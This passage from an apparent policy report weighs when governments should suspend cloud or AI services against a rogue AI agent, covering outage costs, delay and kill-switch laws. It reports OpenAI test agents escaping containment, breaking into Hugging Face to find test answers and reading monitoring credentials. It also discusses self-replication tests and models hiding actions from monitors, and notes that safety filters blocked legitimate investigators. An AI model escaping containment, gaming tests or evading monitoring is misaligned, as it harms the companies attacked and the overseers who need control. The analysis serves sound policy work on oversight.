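Many organisations found ways around the Microsoft outage. Britain's Supreme Court stopped receiving email, but its online portal still worked, and a Toronto hospital network said patient care was unaffected (ABC News, *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities*, 2026). A mass suspension could take down both the email and the portal.

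Two smaller events come closer to a deliberate shutdown. In October 2026, a cable fault cut the main power supply to one of Google's three London zones. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the resulting problems lasted about six hours and affected banks, courts and hospitals. Isolating a single building can therefore do a lot of harm even when the provider has other sites in the same city. In 2024, the software firm CDK Global deliberately shut down its own data centres after criminals broke into its systems, which disrupted about 15,000 car dealerships, according to Mastercard. Anderson Economic Group estimated that the dealers lost about $1 billion. CDK had a confirmed intrusion, though, and switched off only its own services.

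### How the cost changes with time

Surveys often give the cost of an outage per hour. Splunk puts it at about $900,000 for a large company, according to Millward (2026) in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)*, while Haranas cites New Relic's average of $1.85 million for high-impact outages. Both are software companies that sell tools for monitoring computer systems, so they have a reason to publish high figures. Multiplying an hourly average by the length of an outage creates a bigger problem, because it assumes that every hour costs the same.

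The first few hours of a suspension may cost the economy little. An office worker without email can do something else, and a shopper whose card fails may come back tomorrow. Kevin Sylwester, an economist quoted in Southern Illinois University's *SIU experts* (2026), said of the Microsoft outage that if activity rebounded the next day, the overall effect would not be big. He doubted that anyone would see a blip in the economic data six months later. However, a factory with spare capacity can make up a lost day but perhaps not a lost week, and an airline can't go back and sell seats that went empty.

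Costs also spread to other businesses as an outage continues. A cyberattack in August 2025 stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for five weeks, affected more than 5,000 suppliers, and cost the British economy an estimated $2.5 billion, according to Mastercard. A supplier that could survive one week without orders might not survive five. Eventually the cost per day can fall, because customers move to other providers or return to paper.

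Many insurance policies pay nothing for the first 8 to 12 hours of an outage, according to Risk & Insurance's *AWS Outage Loss Estimates Range from $38M to $581M*, so insurers owe little or nothing for a short one, however much it costs. Uncertainty about which claims qualify is one reason insured-loss estimates vary so widely.

In 2018, the London insurance market Lloyd's published a study of a longer failure, using a model from the firm AIR. The model matched American businesses to their cloud providers and estimated the income each would lose. Verisk's *Failure of a Top Cloud Service Provider* reports that the US economy would lose about $15 billion if a top provider went down for three to six days, with a 95% confidence interval of $11 billion to $19 billion. Businesses outside the thousand largest would bear 63% of the loss. The interval covers uncertainty within the model, but the model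 was built before 2018 and doesn't account for businesses' greater dependence on the cloud now.

Researchers who estimate the cost of national internet shutdowns usually start from the whole economy instead. *Internet Shutdowns Cost Countries $2.4 Billion Last Year* (Darrell West, Brookings Institution, 2016) multiplies a country's daily output by the digital economy's share of it and by the number of days the shutdown lasts. This is easy to calculate but assumes that digital activity stops completely and that nobody catches up later. *The Economic Impact of Disruptions to Internet Connectivity* (Deloitte, 2016) estimates that a highly connected country loses 1.9% of its daily output for each day without the internet. More recent tools, such as the Internet Society's NetLoss calculator, statistically compare countries and periods with and without shutdowns. They rely on data from past shutdowns,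 few of which happened in rich countries that run their hospitals and banks on cloud services.

### A range for a day and a week

Combining these methods gives a rough range of costs for an economy the size of the European Union's, which produces about $60 billion a day. Suppose governments suspend half of the cloud computing that serves it, and the affected customers cannot move their work elsewhere. The total cost is the daily output multiplied by the percentages below and the number of days, with knock-on losses added.

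| Assumption | One day, low | One day, high | One week, low | One week, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Output that depends on the cloud** | 30% | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| **Share of the cloud suspended** | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Affected output that stops** | 20% | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| **Stopped output never made up** | 30% | 70% | 50% | 90% |
| **Knock-on losses elsewhere** | +25% | +50% | +25% | +50% |
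| **Days of disruption, with restart** | 1.5 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| **Total cost** | **$1 billion** | **$19 billion** | **$14 billion** | **$170 billion** |

Every number except the size of the economy is a judgement, so the range is wide. A week-long suspension costs 9 to 13 times as much as a one-day suspension because workarounds fail and people can make up less of the lost work.

The other methods help show which end of the range is more plausible. Deloitte's 1.9% implies about $1.1 billion a day, close to the low figure, but it comes from 2016. Lloyd's estimate of $15 billion is close to the low figure for a week, $14 billion, but it covers fewer days and only one provider, in an American economy that was then about the size of the EU's today. The low figure is therefore probably too low. The high figure for a week implies that almost a third of output stops. That would be worse than a week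 in April 2020, the first full month of Britain's pandemic lockdown, when output was about a quarter below February's by the Office for National Statistics' first estimate. The high figure therefore seems close to the limit of what is believable.

Headline cost figures warrant caution in any emergency. In January 2026, the weather company AccuWeather estimated that a winter storm would cost $105 billion to $115 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that six other experts dismissed the figure as far too high and lacking in detail. An official given a single figure for the cost of a suspension should ask for the assumptions behind it.

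The $20 billion cost in the earlier examples is near the top of the range for a one-day suspension. With $10 trillion at stake and a fully effective suspension, the action threshold for a day is at most 0.19%. The 0.9% chance after a first warning is well above that, so the official can suspend without knowing where in the range the true cost lies. For a week, the threshold could be from 0.14% to 1.7%. The 0.9% chance falls within that range, so the official can't tell whether suspending is worthwhile. Better cost estimates are therefore most useful when a suspension might last for days.

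If fallback systems reduced the share of affected output that stops from 50% to 20%, the high estimate of the cost of a one-day suspension would fall from $19 billion to less than $8 billion.

### Halting AI alone costs less, for now

A narrower order could stop AI services and leave general computing running. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) used a survey from late 2024 to estimate that generative AI was saving American workers 1.4% of all working hours, averaged over users and non-users. People use AI much more now, so suppose that halting every AI service would stop between 1.4% and 5% of output, and that workers later catch up at the rates in the table. A one-day halt would cost about $0.3 billion to $2 billion and a one-week halt about $3 billion to $19 billion, roughly a tenth to a quarter of the cost of suspending half the cloud.

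That difference could change the decision after a first warning. With $1 trillion at stake, the highest threshold for suspending general computing for a day is 1.9%, so a first warning may not justify it. For an AI-only halt that works perfectly, the highest threshold is about 0.2%. The official should order an AI-only halt after the first warning even if it would prevent only a quarter of the loss.

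The halt might not prevent even a quarter, because the agent in Dublin rents ordinary accounts and could keep running after an operator switches off the well-known AI services. The cost is also likely to rise as companies give AI agents jobs that no employee still knows how to do. Time saved is a reasonable measure of that cost only while there is still a worker who can go back to the old method. One sign of growing dependence is that the English health service agreed this year to give Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, to half a million clinicians and support staff (Lowden and Pye, *NHS among UK services impacted by global Microsoft outage*, 2026).

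Suspending general computing would also stop a good deal of AI. During the November outage, Copilot lost access to the emails, calendars and files it works with, according to *Microsoft 365 Was Down for Hours* (Sunny K S, 2026). Some services involving Anthropic's chatbot Claude also failed, so an AI company can lose service because another company's office software has broken.

Dependence on a few providers makes all of these losses larger. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about 58% of the cloud market in 2020 and 63% by 2025, according to Synergy Research Group figures cited in *The State as Tenant* (Commuri, 2026). Governments could suspend half the market with orders to very few companies, but the remaining providers would have little spare capacity for the customers who lost service.

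### Patients may die in a false alarm

Estimates of lost output leave out any deaths a suspension causes. Most research on what happens to patients when hospitals lose their computers looks at ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's systems and demand payment. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) matched such attacks on American hospitals with records from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from about 3 in 100 to about 4 in 100. The researchers estimated that attacks between 2016 and 2021 killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients.

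When one hospital loses its computer systems, neighbouring hospitals are strained too. Dameff and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied two emergency departments in San Diego during an attack on a nearby hospital group. More ambulances arrived, and the number of patients who left without seeing a doctor more than doubled. In a mass suspension, the neighbours might lose their own systems as well and be unable to take anyone.

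A ransomware attack can disable nearly everything in a hospital for weeks, so it is probably worse than losing cloud services for a day. The CrowdStrike failure was shorter but more widespread. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully and colleagues (2025) scanned hospital networks from outside and found disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they could assess. Some of the failed services supported patient care directly, but the study did not measure whether patients were harmed.

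Even a small rise in mortality could affect the decision. If a week's suspension cut off the computer systems of hospitals with 100,000 inpatients in total, and one more patient in every 100 died, as in the ransomware study, there would be 1,000 additional deaths. At $10 million a life, a little below the values American regulators use, those deaths would add $10 billion to the cost, almost doubling the low figure for a week. If the hospitals had working copies of urgent records and only one more patient in 1,000 died, the deaths would add $1 billion.

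### Voters see the shutdown but not the disaster it prevented

The provider usually takes the blame for an accidental outage. Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business, said of the November outage that "we let the world down", according to Ehsan. If the government ordered a suspension, the provider would blame the government, which might be unable to prove that the suspension had prevented anything.

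Voters give politicians little credit for preventing disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American disaster spending with votes in presidential elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparedness, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. A suspension is likely to be less popular than preparedness spending, since it cancels people's appointments and blocks their payments.

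Officials can lose their jobs over precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and some of them developed a rare nerve disorder. The next administration dismissed David Sencer, the health official who had recommended the programme. In Dublin, an official who suspended shared computing after the first warning would have about a 99% chance of finding no rogue agent and having to defend the shutdown.

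People can support a disruptive precaution when they see the danger for themselves. Bol, Giani and colleagues (2021) surveyed people in 15 western European countries in early 2020 for *The Effect of COVID-19 Lockdowns on Political Support* and found that lockdowns increased support for the governing party and trust in government. But the news at the time was full of reports of deaths, whereas most people would know about the rogue agent only from officials. Publishing the evidence quickly might win some support, though the agent's operators or the agent itself could learn from it.

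### A false alarm can outlast the outage abroad

A mistaken suspension in Ireland would also harm people whose governments had not agreed to it, as the American order in June harmed foreign users of two Anthropic models. This could cause a dispute even between friendly countries, as a food scare did in 2011. That May, health officials in Hamburg named Spanish cucumbers as the source of a deadly *E. coli* outbreak. Within days, further tests showed that the cucumbers were not the source, and investigators later blamed sprouts from a German farm. By then buyers across Europe had stopped ordering Spanish vegetables, and growers put their losses at about €200 million a week. Spain demanded compensation and considered legal action against Hamburg.

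Germany and Spain could take their dispute to the European Union, which paid growers in several countries, and so could Ireland and Portugal. The United States and China have no comparable institution. If China closed an American company's data centres over an alarm that it refused to explain, the US government might treat the closure as a trade measure or an attack and respond in kind. C would also include the harm from that response.

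A misunderstanding about a suspension can be far more dangerous than the outage itself. In January 1995, Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the crews. A sudden loss of government networks could cause similar confusion, especially if the suspension also disrupted the channels officials would use to explain it.

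Foreign customers might also move their computing elsewhere. Ehsan expects Microsoft's large customers to bring up the November outage when they renegotiate contracts but thinks it unlikely that many will leave. Ireland could find it harder to reassure customers, because they can ask Microsoft for better engineering but can't negotiate with a foreign government over when it may shut down a hospital's computing. An agreement with Portugal and Denmark on when to suspend, and whom to call first, would reassure some of those customers. It would have to work during a cloud outage, so the telephone numbers should be on paper.

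## What waiting would cost

Waiting for better evidence makes a mistaken suspension less likely, but if the threat is real, the harm may grow in the meantime. How long the official in Dublin can reasonably wait depends mainly on how fast the harm grows.

### Steady loss, doubling loss and deadlines

Suppose an agent has done $1 billion of harm by the first warning, and a suspension would stop further harm but not undo the harm already done. The harm might rise steadily, as when thieves drain the same amount from bank accounts every hour. It might double at regular intervals, as when every copy of a program makes more copies. Or it might stay level until a point of no return, such as when the agent reaches machines that nobody can find.

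| Time since the first warning | Steady: $1 billion every six hours | Exponential: doubles every six hours | Point of no return after 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| **6 hours** | $2 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| **12 hours** | $3 billion | $4 billion | $1 billion |
| **24 hours** | $5 billion | $16 billion | $1 billion |
| **48 hours** | $9 billion | $256 billion | $1,000 billion |

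If the harm starts at $1 billion and doubles every six hours, delaying the decision by one day makes the harm 16 times as large. The first day of delay adds $15 billion, and the second adds $240 billion. In general, a delay of t hours multiplies the harm by 2^(t/d), where d is the doubling time in hours. The official would need a good estimate of d, because a one-day delay multiplies the harm by 256 if d is three hours but only by four if d is twelve.

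The total harm so far doesn't reliably show which pattern the official is facing. After six hours, the steady and exponential threats have both done $2 billion of harm. The threat with a deadline looks the mildest of the three for more than a day. When Stix and colleagues compared loss-of-control scenarios, they scored persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt) separately from severity. The official has more time to investigate a severe threat that people could still interrupt tomorrow than a milder one that becomes permanent tonight.

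No threat keeps doubling forever, since an epidemic runs out of people to infect and a program runs out of machines. Delay therefore does the most harm when the threat is already large and still has room to grow. Once it has no room left, a suspension is as disruptive as before but prevents very little.

In the earlier example with $10 trillion at stake, waiting for a second test made sense as long as the delay added less than about $1.2 trillion to the loss. Harm that starts at $1 billion and doubles every six hours takes about two and a half days to grow by that much. Harm that starts at $100 billion takes about 22 hours.

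The official may not know when the point of no return will come. If it is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 20 hours, each hour of waiting adds a 5% chance of losing the whole $10 trillion, or $500 billion on average if the threat is real. The official can then wait only about two and a half hours for the test. The expected loss grows steadily, much as it would if damage were occurring every hour, even if nothing visible happens for most of the day.

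### How long it took to stop OpenAI's agents

The breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, is unusually well documented. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Agents running on these models got out and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
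|---|---|
| **8 July, 00:06** | Agents reach the internet from OpenAI's test environment. |
| **11 July, 04:38** | They obtain confidential data from Hugging Face's working systems. |
| **13 July, 14:14** | They take their last recorded action there, after Hugging Face's security team has cut network access. |
| **16 July** | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing whose models were responsible. |
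| **19 July, 12:03** | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems. |
| **19 July, 17:37** | OpenAI starts stopping the tests. |
| **20 July** | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the breach and informs Hugging Face. |
| **21 July** | OpenAI publicly discloses its models' role. |

Most of these times come from the technical report OpenAI published in August. The time of the last action comes from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), in which the IT firm noze summarizes Hugging Face's own account.

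Once the agents had a foothold, they needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator control over several of Hugging Face's clusters, or groups of linked servers, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its customers use.

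The agents' activity rose sharply, then fell. noze counts 1,135 actions on Friday 10 July, 7,677 on Saturday and 3,892 on Sunday. Anyone judging the danger by Friday's activity would have badly underestimated Saturday's. But the number of actions is only a rough guide to the harm, because one stolen password can matter more than a thousand failed attempts.

People took much longer to understand what was happening. Several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts during the attack, but nobody connected them in time. The company has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI noticed the activity on its own systems almost six days after Hugging Face stopped the intrusion. It began stopping the tests five and a half hours later, and in that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's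 security monitoring tool.

OpenAI had also missed earlier chances. On 27 June, an alert led its staff to agents moving through the network in unexpected ways, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. An internal team had noticed forbidden internet access a month earlier, according to Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reports that agents were already hijacking Hugging Face accounts in May. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the May activity to the July breach.

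OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. If a threat doubled every six hours, waiting that extra day would make it 16 times as large. But OpenAI is judging its own monitoring in hindsight, and an earlier page would have helped only if someone had acted on it. In June, staff received an alert and let the test run. OpenAI's new rule that staff must pause unless they can disprove an alert within 30 minutes may therefore matter as much as the better detector.

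The incident is much weaker evidence about mass suspension, because nobody needed one. Hugging Face removed the agents from its own servers, and OpenAI could stop them because the models were running on its machines. The agents were trying to score well on a test, not to survive a shutdown. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the immediate consequences as limited but points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done far more harm. It is still unknown how fast a hostile system would spread or whether a suspension would catch it.

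Governments may also lose time because companies don't have to report every incident to them. California and New York require large AI companies to report an incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Booth notes that OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to disclose this one. The official in Dublin may have until midnight only because a developer chose to call at two.

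### Software that spreads faster than people can decide

Self-spreading programs, called worms, give a better idea of how fast a threat can grow. In January 2003, the Slammer worm infected most of the 75,000 computers it reached within ten minutes. A minister who needed half an hour to decide on a shutdown would have acted twenty minutes too late to prevent most of those infections. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore et al., 2003) estimates that the number of infected computers at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the spread slowed only because the worm's own traffic clogged the networks. Slammer was not designed to destroy anything, but the congestion put bank machines out of service and disrupted flights.

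Other worms leave more time. Code Red, which spread in 2001, doubled about every 37 minutes and took most of a day to reach 359,000 computers. WannaCry, which locked people's files and demanded payment, began spreading on the morning of 12 May 2017 and eventually hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. About seven hours after it appeared, a British security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered a web address he had found in its code. To his surprise, this stopped most new infections, and it mattered more than any decision a government had made.

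WannaCry also shows that services may go down even if the central authority waits. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts in England. More than half of the disrupted trusts were not infected. Some had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough. If the official in Dublin says nothing all afternoon, hospitals and banks that hear rumours may start disconnecting themselves without coordinating or stopping the agent.

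Microsoft had released fixes months before both the Slammer and WannaCry attacks, but many organisations had not installed them. Preparation can still limit the harm from a threat that doubles in seconds, when a human decision during the emergency would come too late.

An advanced AI model probably couldn't copy itself as fast as Slammer, which was only 376 bytes. A large model might take up a terabyte, more than two billion times as much, and would need specialised chips to run well. Sending a terabyte over a fast connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 13 minutes, so the number of copies couldn't double in seconds, but it could double every few hours if the system kept finding suitable machines. An agent can also release a small conventional worm, or do harm on many computers without moving its model to any of them, as OpenAI's agents did.

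*RepliBench* (2025), by Sid Black and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, tested whether AI systems could keep themselves running on outside computers. It split this into getting money and computing power, copying the model, setting up the copy and keeping it running. The best models managed many of the separate tasks but had trouble with identity checks and with building a lasting setup. The paper concluded that those models did not pose a credible threat of self-replication. In December 2025, the Institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%, although it still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

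Much stronger models have come out since. OpenAI (2026) cites a more recent evaluation by the Institute, in which models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain complex hacking operations over long periods. The July breach supports that finding, since agents kept working on other companies' machines for days. But the tests measure whether a system can complete a task, not how quickly its copies would multiply while people tried to stop them, so nobody can yet give the official a doubling time.

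### Guadeloupe and Armero

Officials near a volcano that may erupt face a similar choice, because the signs are often ambiguous, they don't know how long they have to act, and an evacuation is very expensive. Two cases nine years apart went wrong in opposite ways.

In July 1976, La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, began a series of steam explosions. Scientists argued in public about whether molten rock was rising underneath. Some reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash, which would have meant it was, but they had misidentified the material. The volcanologist Haroun Tazieff insisted there was little danger. In August, the authorities evacuated more than 70,000 people. An international panel judged in November that a major eruption was unlikely, and people began to go home, some after months away. No major eruption followed, and the evacuation had badly damaged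 the island's economy.

By the autumn of 1985, the Colombian volcano Nevado del Ruiz had been restless for about a year. In October, scientists produced a map showing that mudflows could reach the town of Armero, and critics called it alarmist. On the afternoon of 13 November, ash began to fall on the town, and residents were told to stay calm. The main eruption started just after nine in the evening. It melted part of the summit's ice, and the mudflows reached Armero about two and a half hours later. They killed some 23,000 people, most of them in Armero, although high ground was within walking distance. The volcanologist Barry Voight (1990) blamed human error rather than a lack of scientific knowledge. In his account, the authorities did not want to pay for an early evacuation or a false alarm, so they waited too long.

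These cases do not prove that officials should always evacuate. People remember them because the mistakes were so large, and a fair test would include the many volcanoes that showed signs of erupting but didn't erupt. The decision on Guadeloupe may have been right, given what the authorities knew in August. Most governments would accept a long evacuation if there were a 5% chance of an eruption that would kill thousands.

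The volcano's visible eruption gave people in Armero proof of the danger more than two hours before the mud arrived, but the authorities had no working plan for warning everyone and moving them at night. An official who intends to wait for proof must therefore leave time to carry out the order. If the Irish buildings have to be closed by midnight and closing them takes two hours, the official has to decide by ten o'clock.

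Guadeloupe had the opposite problem. The authorities could evacuate people quickly but had no agreed test for letting them return, so the evacuation lasted for months, even though it was a precaution against an eruption that might have come within days.

### What one week meant in March 2020

The early COVID-19 pandemic allows a rough estimate of the harm done by delay when a threat is growing exponentially. In *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* (2020), Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman modelled infections in every American county and people's travel between counties, fitting the model to cases and deaths reported up to 3 May 2020. They then reran it as if the mid-March restrictions, and the fall in transmission that followed, had come earlier. They estimated that starting one week earlier would have prevented about half of the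 roughly 65,000 deaths reported by 3 May, and that starting two weeks earlier would have prevented more than four-fifths.

The researchers had to assume that people would have changed their behaviour just as much in early March, when there had been few deaths and many people weren't yet afraid. If fewer had complied, the benefit would have been smaller. The comparison also stops on 3 May, so some of the deaths counted as prevented might only have been delayed. The model doesn't include the economic and social costs of longer restrictions.

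The study also looks back at a threat that proved real, so it helps estimate the loss from delay but not the chance that a new threat is real.

### What a delay can buy

Waiting can also lead to a much better decision. If a government had ordered a mass suspension on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced that AI agents had broken into its systems, it would not have known whose models they were or where they were running. Hugging Face had also already ended the intrusion on its own servers. Four days later, Hugging Face and OpenAI had compared their evidence, and stopping one company's tests was enough. The delay did some harm, because the agents broke further into OpenAI's systems on 19 July, but almost certainly far less than suspending half of Europe's cloud for a day would have done. On 16 July, nobody could have been sure that waiting would do so little harm.

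Investigators may also need less time than they used to. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and says this took hours rather than the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Hugging Face then switched to a model it could run on its own machines. An official who plans to wait for an investigation should find out beforehand whether the investigators' tools will work.

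A short delay can also make the suspension less harmful. With an hour's notice, the hospital group in Portugal could print its appointment lists and urgent records, and the Danish bank could finish processing payments. Suppose this would reduce the cost of a suspension from $20 billion to $15 billion. After the first warning, when the chance of a real threat is 0.9%, an hour's delay is worthwhile unless it would add more than about $560 billion to the loss from a real threat. If a second test confirms the warning, the chance rises to 14% and the limit falls to about $36 billion.

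Giving notice therefore does the least harm at the beginning, when the official is least sure that anyone will need it. The official could tell hospitals to start printing at two o'clock, as the investigation begins, and still decide later whether to shut the buildings down. The message should not go through the suspect machines, since the agent might be reading it.

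## What evidence is enough and whose warnings are believed

The official in Dublin will have to justify the decision to a minister or a court, and neither is likely to accept "a 0.9% chance" as a reason to cut off a hospital. Lawyers ask whether the evidence meets a standard of proof. Most of that evidence will come from companies that stand to gain or lose from a shutdown, so the official will also have to decide whom to believe.

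### Courts usually want far more certainty than the arithmetic requires

Courts state their standards of evidence in words. Police can stop someone on reasonable suspicion, and "reasonable grounds to believe" is somewhat more demanding. Most civil claims require proof on the balance of probabilities, which means the claim is more likely to be true than not. American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence for some more serious decisions, such as confining a person to a mental hospital indefinitely. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

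Judges rarely attach numbers to these phrases, but American federal judges did so in a survey that the legal scholar C. M. A. McCauliff published in 1982. The table below uses rounded averages from that survey, except for the balance of probabilities, which is 50% by definition. The last column gives the loss that would justify acting at each standard's probability, if a suspension costs $20 billion and works completely.

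| Standard | Rough probability | Loss that would justify this standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasonable suspicion** | 30% | $67 billion |
| **Probable cause, similar to reasonable grounds to believe** | 45% | $44 billion |
| **Balance of probabilities** | 50% | $40 billion |
| **Clear and convincing evidence** | 75% | $27 billion |
| **Beyond reasonable doubt** | 90% | $22 billion |

The civil standard, the balance of probabilities, makes sense when the two possible mistakes are equally bad. Wrongly making a defendant pay $1 million is about as bad as wrongly denying a claimant $1 million, so the court sides with whoever is more likely to be right. With $10 trillion at stake, the two mistakes are far from equal. The action threshold is a probability of 0.2%, and the civil standard's threshold of 50% is 250 times as high.

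In the earlier example, a warning and one confirming test raise the chance of a real threat to only 14%, less than the judges associated with reasonable suspicion. A second confirming test raises it to about 75%, which is enough for a civil court, but the agent may have spread by then. The civil standard can also be too low. In the mildest scenario Apollo Research estimated, with a loss of $30 billion, the threshold for a shutdown is 67%, so an official could meet the civil standard and still do more harm than good.

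English child-protection law has a more practical approach than writing a figure such as "0.2%" into a law, because no judge could distinguish 0.2% from 0.02% on an afternoon's evidence. In 1995 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that harm to a child was "likely" if it was a real possibility that a court could not sensibly ignore, given how grave the harm would be. The facts behind the fear still had to be more likely than not to be true.

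A shutdown law could work the same way. The government would have to prove to the civil standard that the eleven suspicious accounts exist and that nobody authorised them. Once it had, even quite a small chance that those facts would lead to a catastrophe could justify a shutdown, as long as the catastrophe was large enough. This would make it harder for a minister to act on invented evidence, without requiring proof of a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Somebody would still have to decide how grave the harm might be, and estimates for loss of control vary enormously.

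### Three proposals for when a government may act

The AI Kill Switch Act, which is H.R. 9917 in the U.S. Congress, would let the homeland security secretary order a company to restrict or shut down its model after determining that a "covered incident has occurred". Any of the following would count:

- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the damage reaches $100 million.
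- A model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

"Has occurred" rules out acting on a forecast, but the incident can be minor. A model that hides one action from a monitor qualifies even if it does no damage. The secretary must be sure that an incident has happened, and the response must be proportionate to it. This standard could allow the secretary to act against a dangerous system as soon as it conceals something, but it could also make an ordinary fault look like grounds for an emergency order.

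The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which could be a serious gap. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities when they broke into Hugging Face, so a company in that position could argue that the law did not apply. The government could reply that the test stopped being structured once the agents reached the internet. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment but does not define "other structured testing".

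A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey the order in the meantime or risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would be considered denied. A mistaken order could therefore last a week before the company learned that its request had failed. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it. The bill doesn't specify how sure the secretary must be, and American courts usually defer to agencies on questions of fact.

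Under NC12, Alex Sobel's amendment to the British cyber security bill, the minister must have "reasonable grounds to believe" before acting both that an AI system has contributed to a failure and that it poses a catastrophic risk. The amendment defines such a risk as a "reasonable likelihood" of large-scale disruption, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. The minister therefore needs good reason to think that a danger exists, but doesn't have to think that the catastrophe will probably happen. A small chance of an enormous disaster might be enough if judges read "reasonable likelihood" as the House of Lords read "likely" in 1995, but the minister would have to wait much longer if they read it as "probably".

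The report to Parliament, required within seven days, would come too late to prevent a mistaken shutdown but could put pressure on a minister who had let one continue.

Anthropic's draft bill for Congress would be the hardest to use. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) gives similar figures. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

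The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer, its users and the public. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) reports an objection from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model running. The $1 billion minimum covers some of that harm, but only as a yes-or-no test, so a judge who followed the draft literally would give a $2 billion threat and a $10 trillion threat the same weight. Hashim does say the draft has better provisions on containment failures than the FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill in Congress.

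### The same afternoon under each proposal

Suppose the Irish buildings were in Virginia when we apply the two American proposals and in London when we apply the British one, with the rest of the case unchanged. The chance of a real threat is 0.9% at two o'clock, and a second test raises it to 14% at four.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | NC12 | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | Homeland security secretary | A minister | A federal judge |
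| **What they could stop** | A large company's model | A data centre, or an AI system in it | A model's release or use |
| **Could they act at 2 p.m.?** | Only if they are sure the agent has hidden something or is pursuing an unintended goal | Probably not | Almost certainly not |
| **Could they act at 4 p.m.?** | As at 2 p.m., but with more evidence | Arguably | Probably not |
| **Main check on a mistake** | Request to reconsider, then a court | Report to Parliament within seven days | Court approval beforehand |
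| **Status in early December 2026** | Before the House, not law | Not law, and the government opposes such a switch | Never introduced, and under revision |

The secretary might find a reason to act most easily, because the chance that some agent has falsified some logs could be much higher than 0.9% even if the chance of a serious threat is not. But the order could go only to a company that offers an advanced model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The developer may qualify, but it can't reach the rented machines. The licensed firm may be too small, and the cloud company would qualify only if it sold access to such a model itself. The secretary could therefore find that an incident had occurred but have nobody useful to send the order to.

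The British minister could close the building, but might struggle to show that the escaped copy fits NC12's definition. NC12 covers AI systems that are available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services, and a copy running secretly on eleven accounts is available to neither. The minister's lawyers could argue that the public uses the same underlying model, but they would be testing that argument for the first time during an emergency. Ministers would also have to write regulations under NC12 before it had any effect.

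American judges can issue emergency orders within hours, so a hearing before midnight is possible. If the judge applied the ordinary civil standard to the danger itself, a 14% chance would not be enough. An order against the developer would not stop the copy in Virginia.

Both American proposals also rely on reports that could arrive too late. The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident. Anthropic's draft would give evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk, so an evaluator whose 72 hours began at two o'clock could report more than two and a half days after the agent had copied itself.

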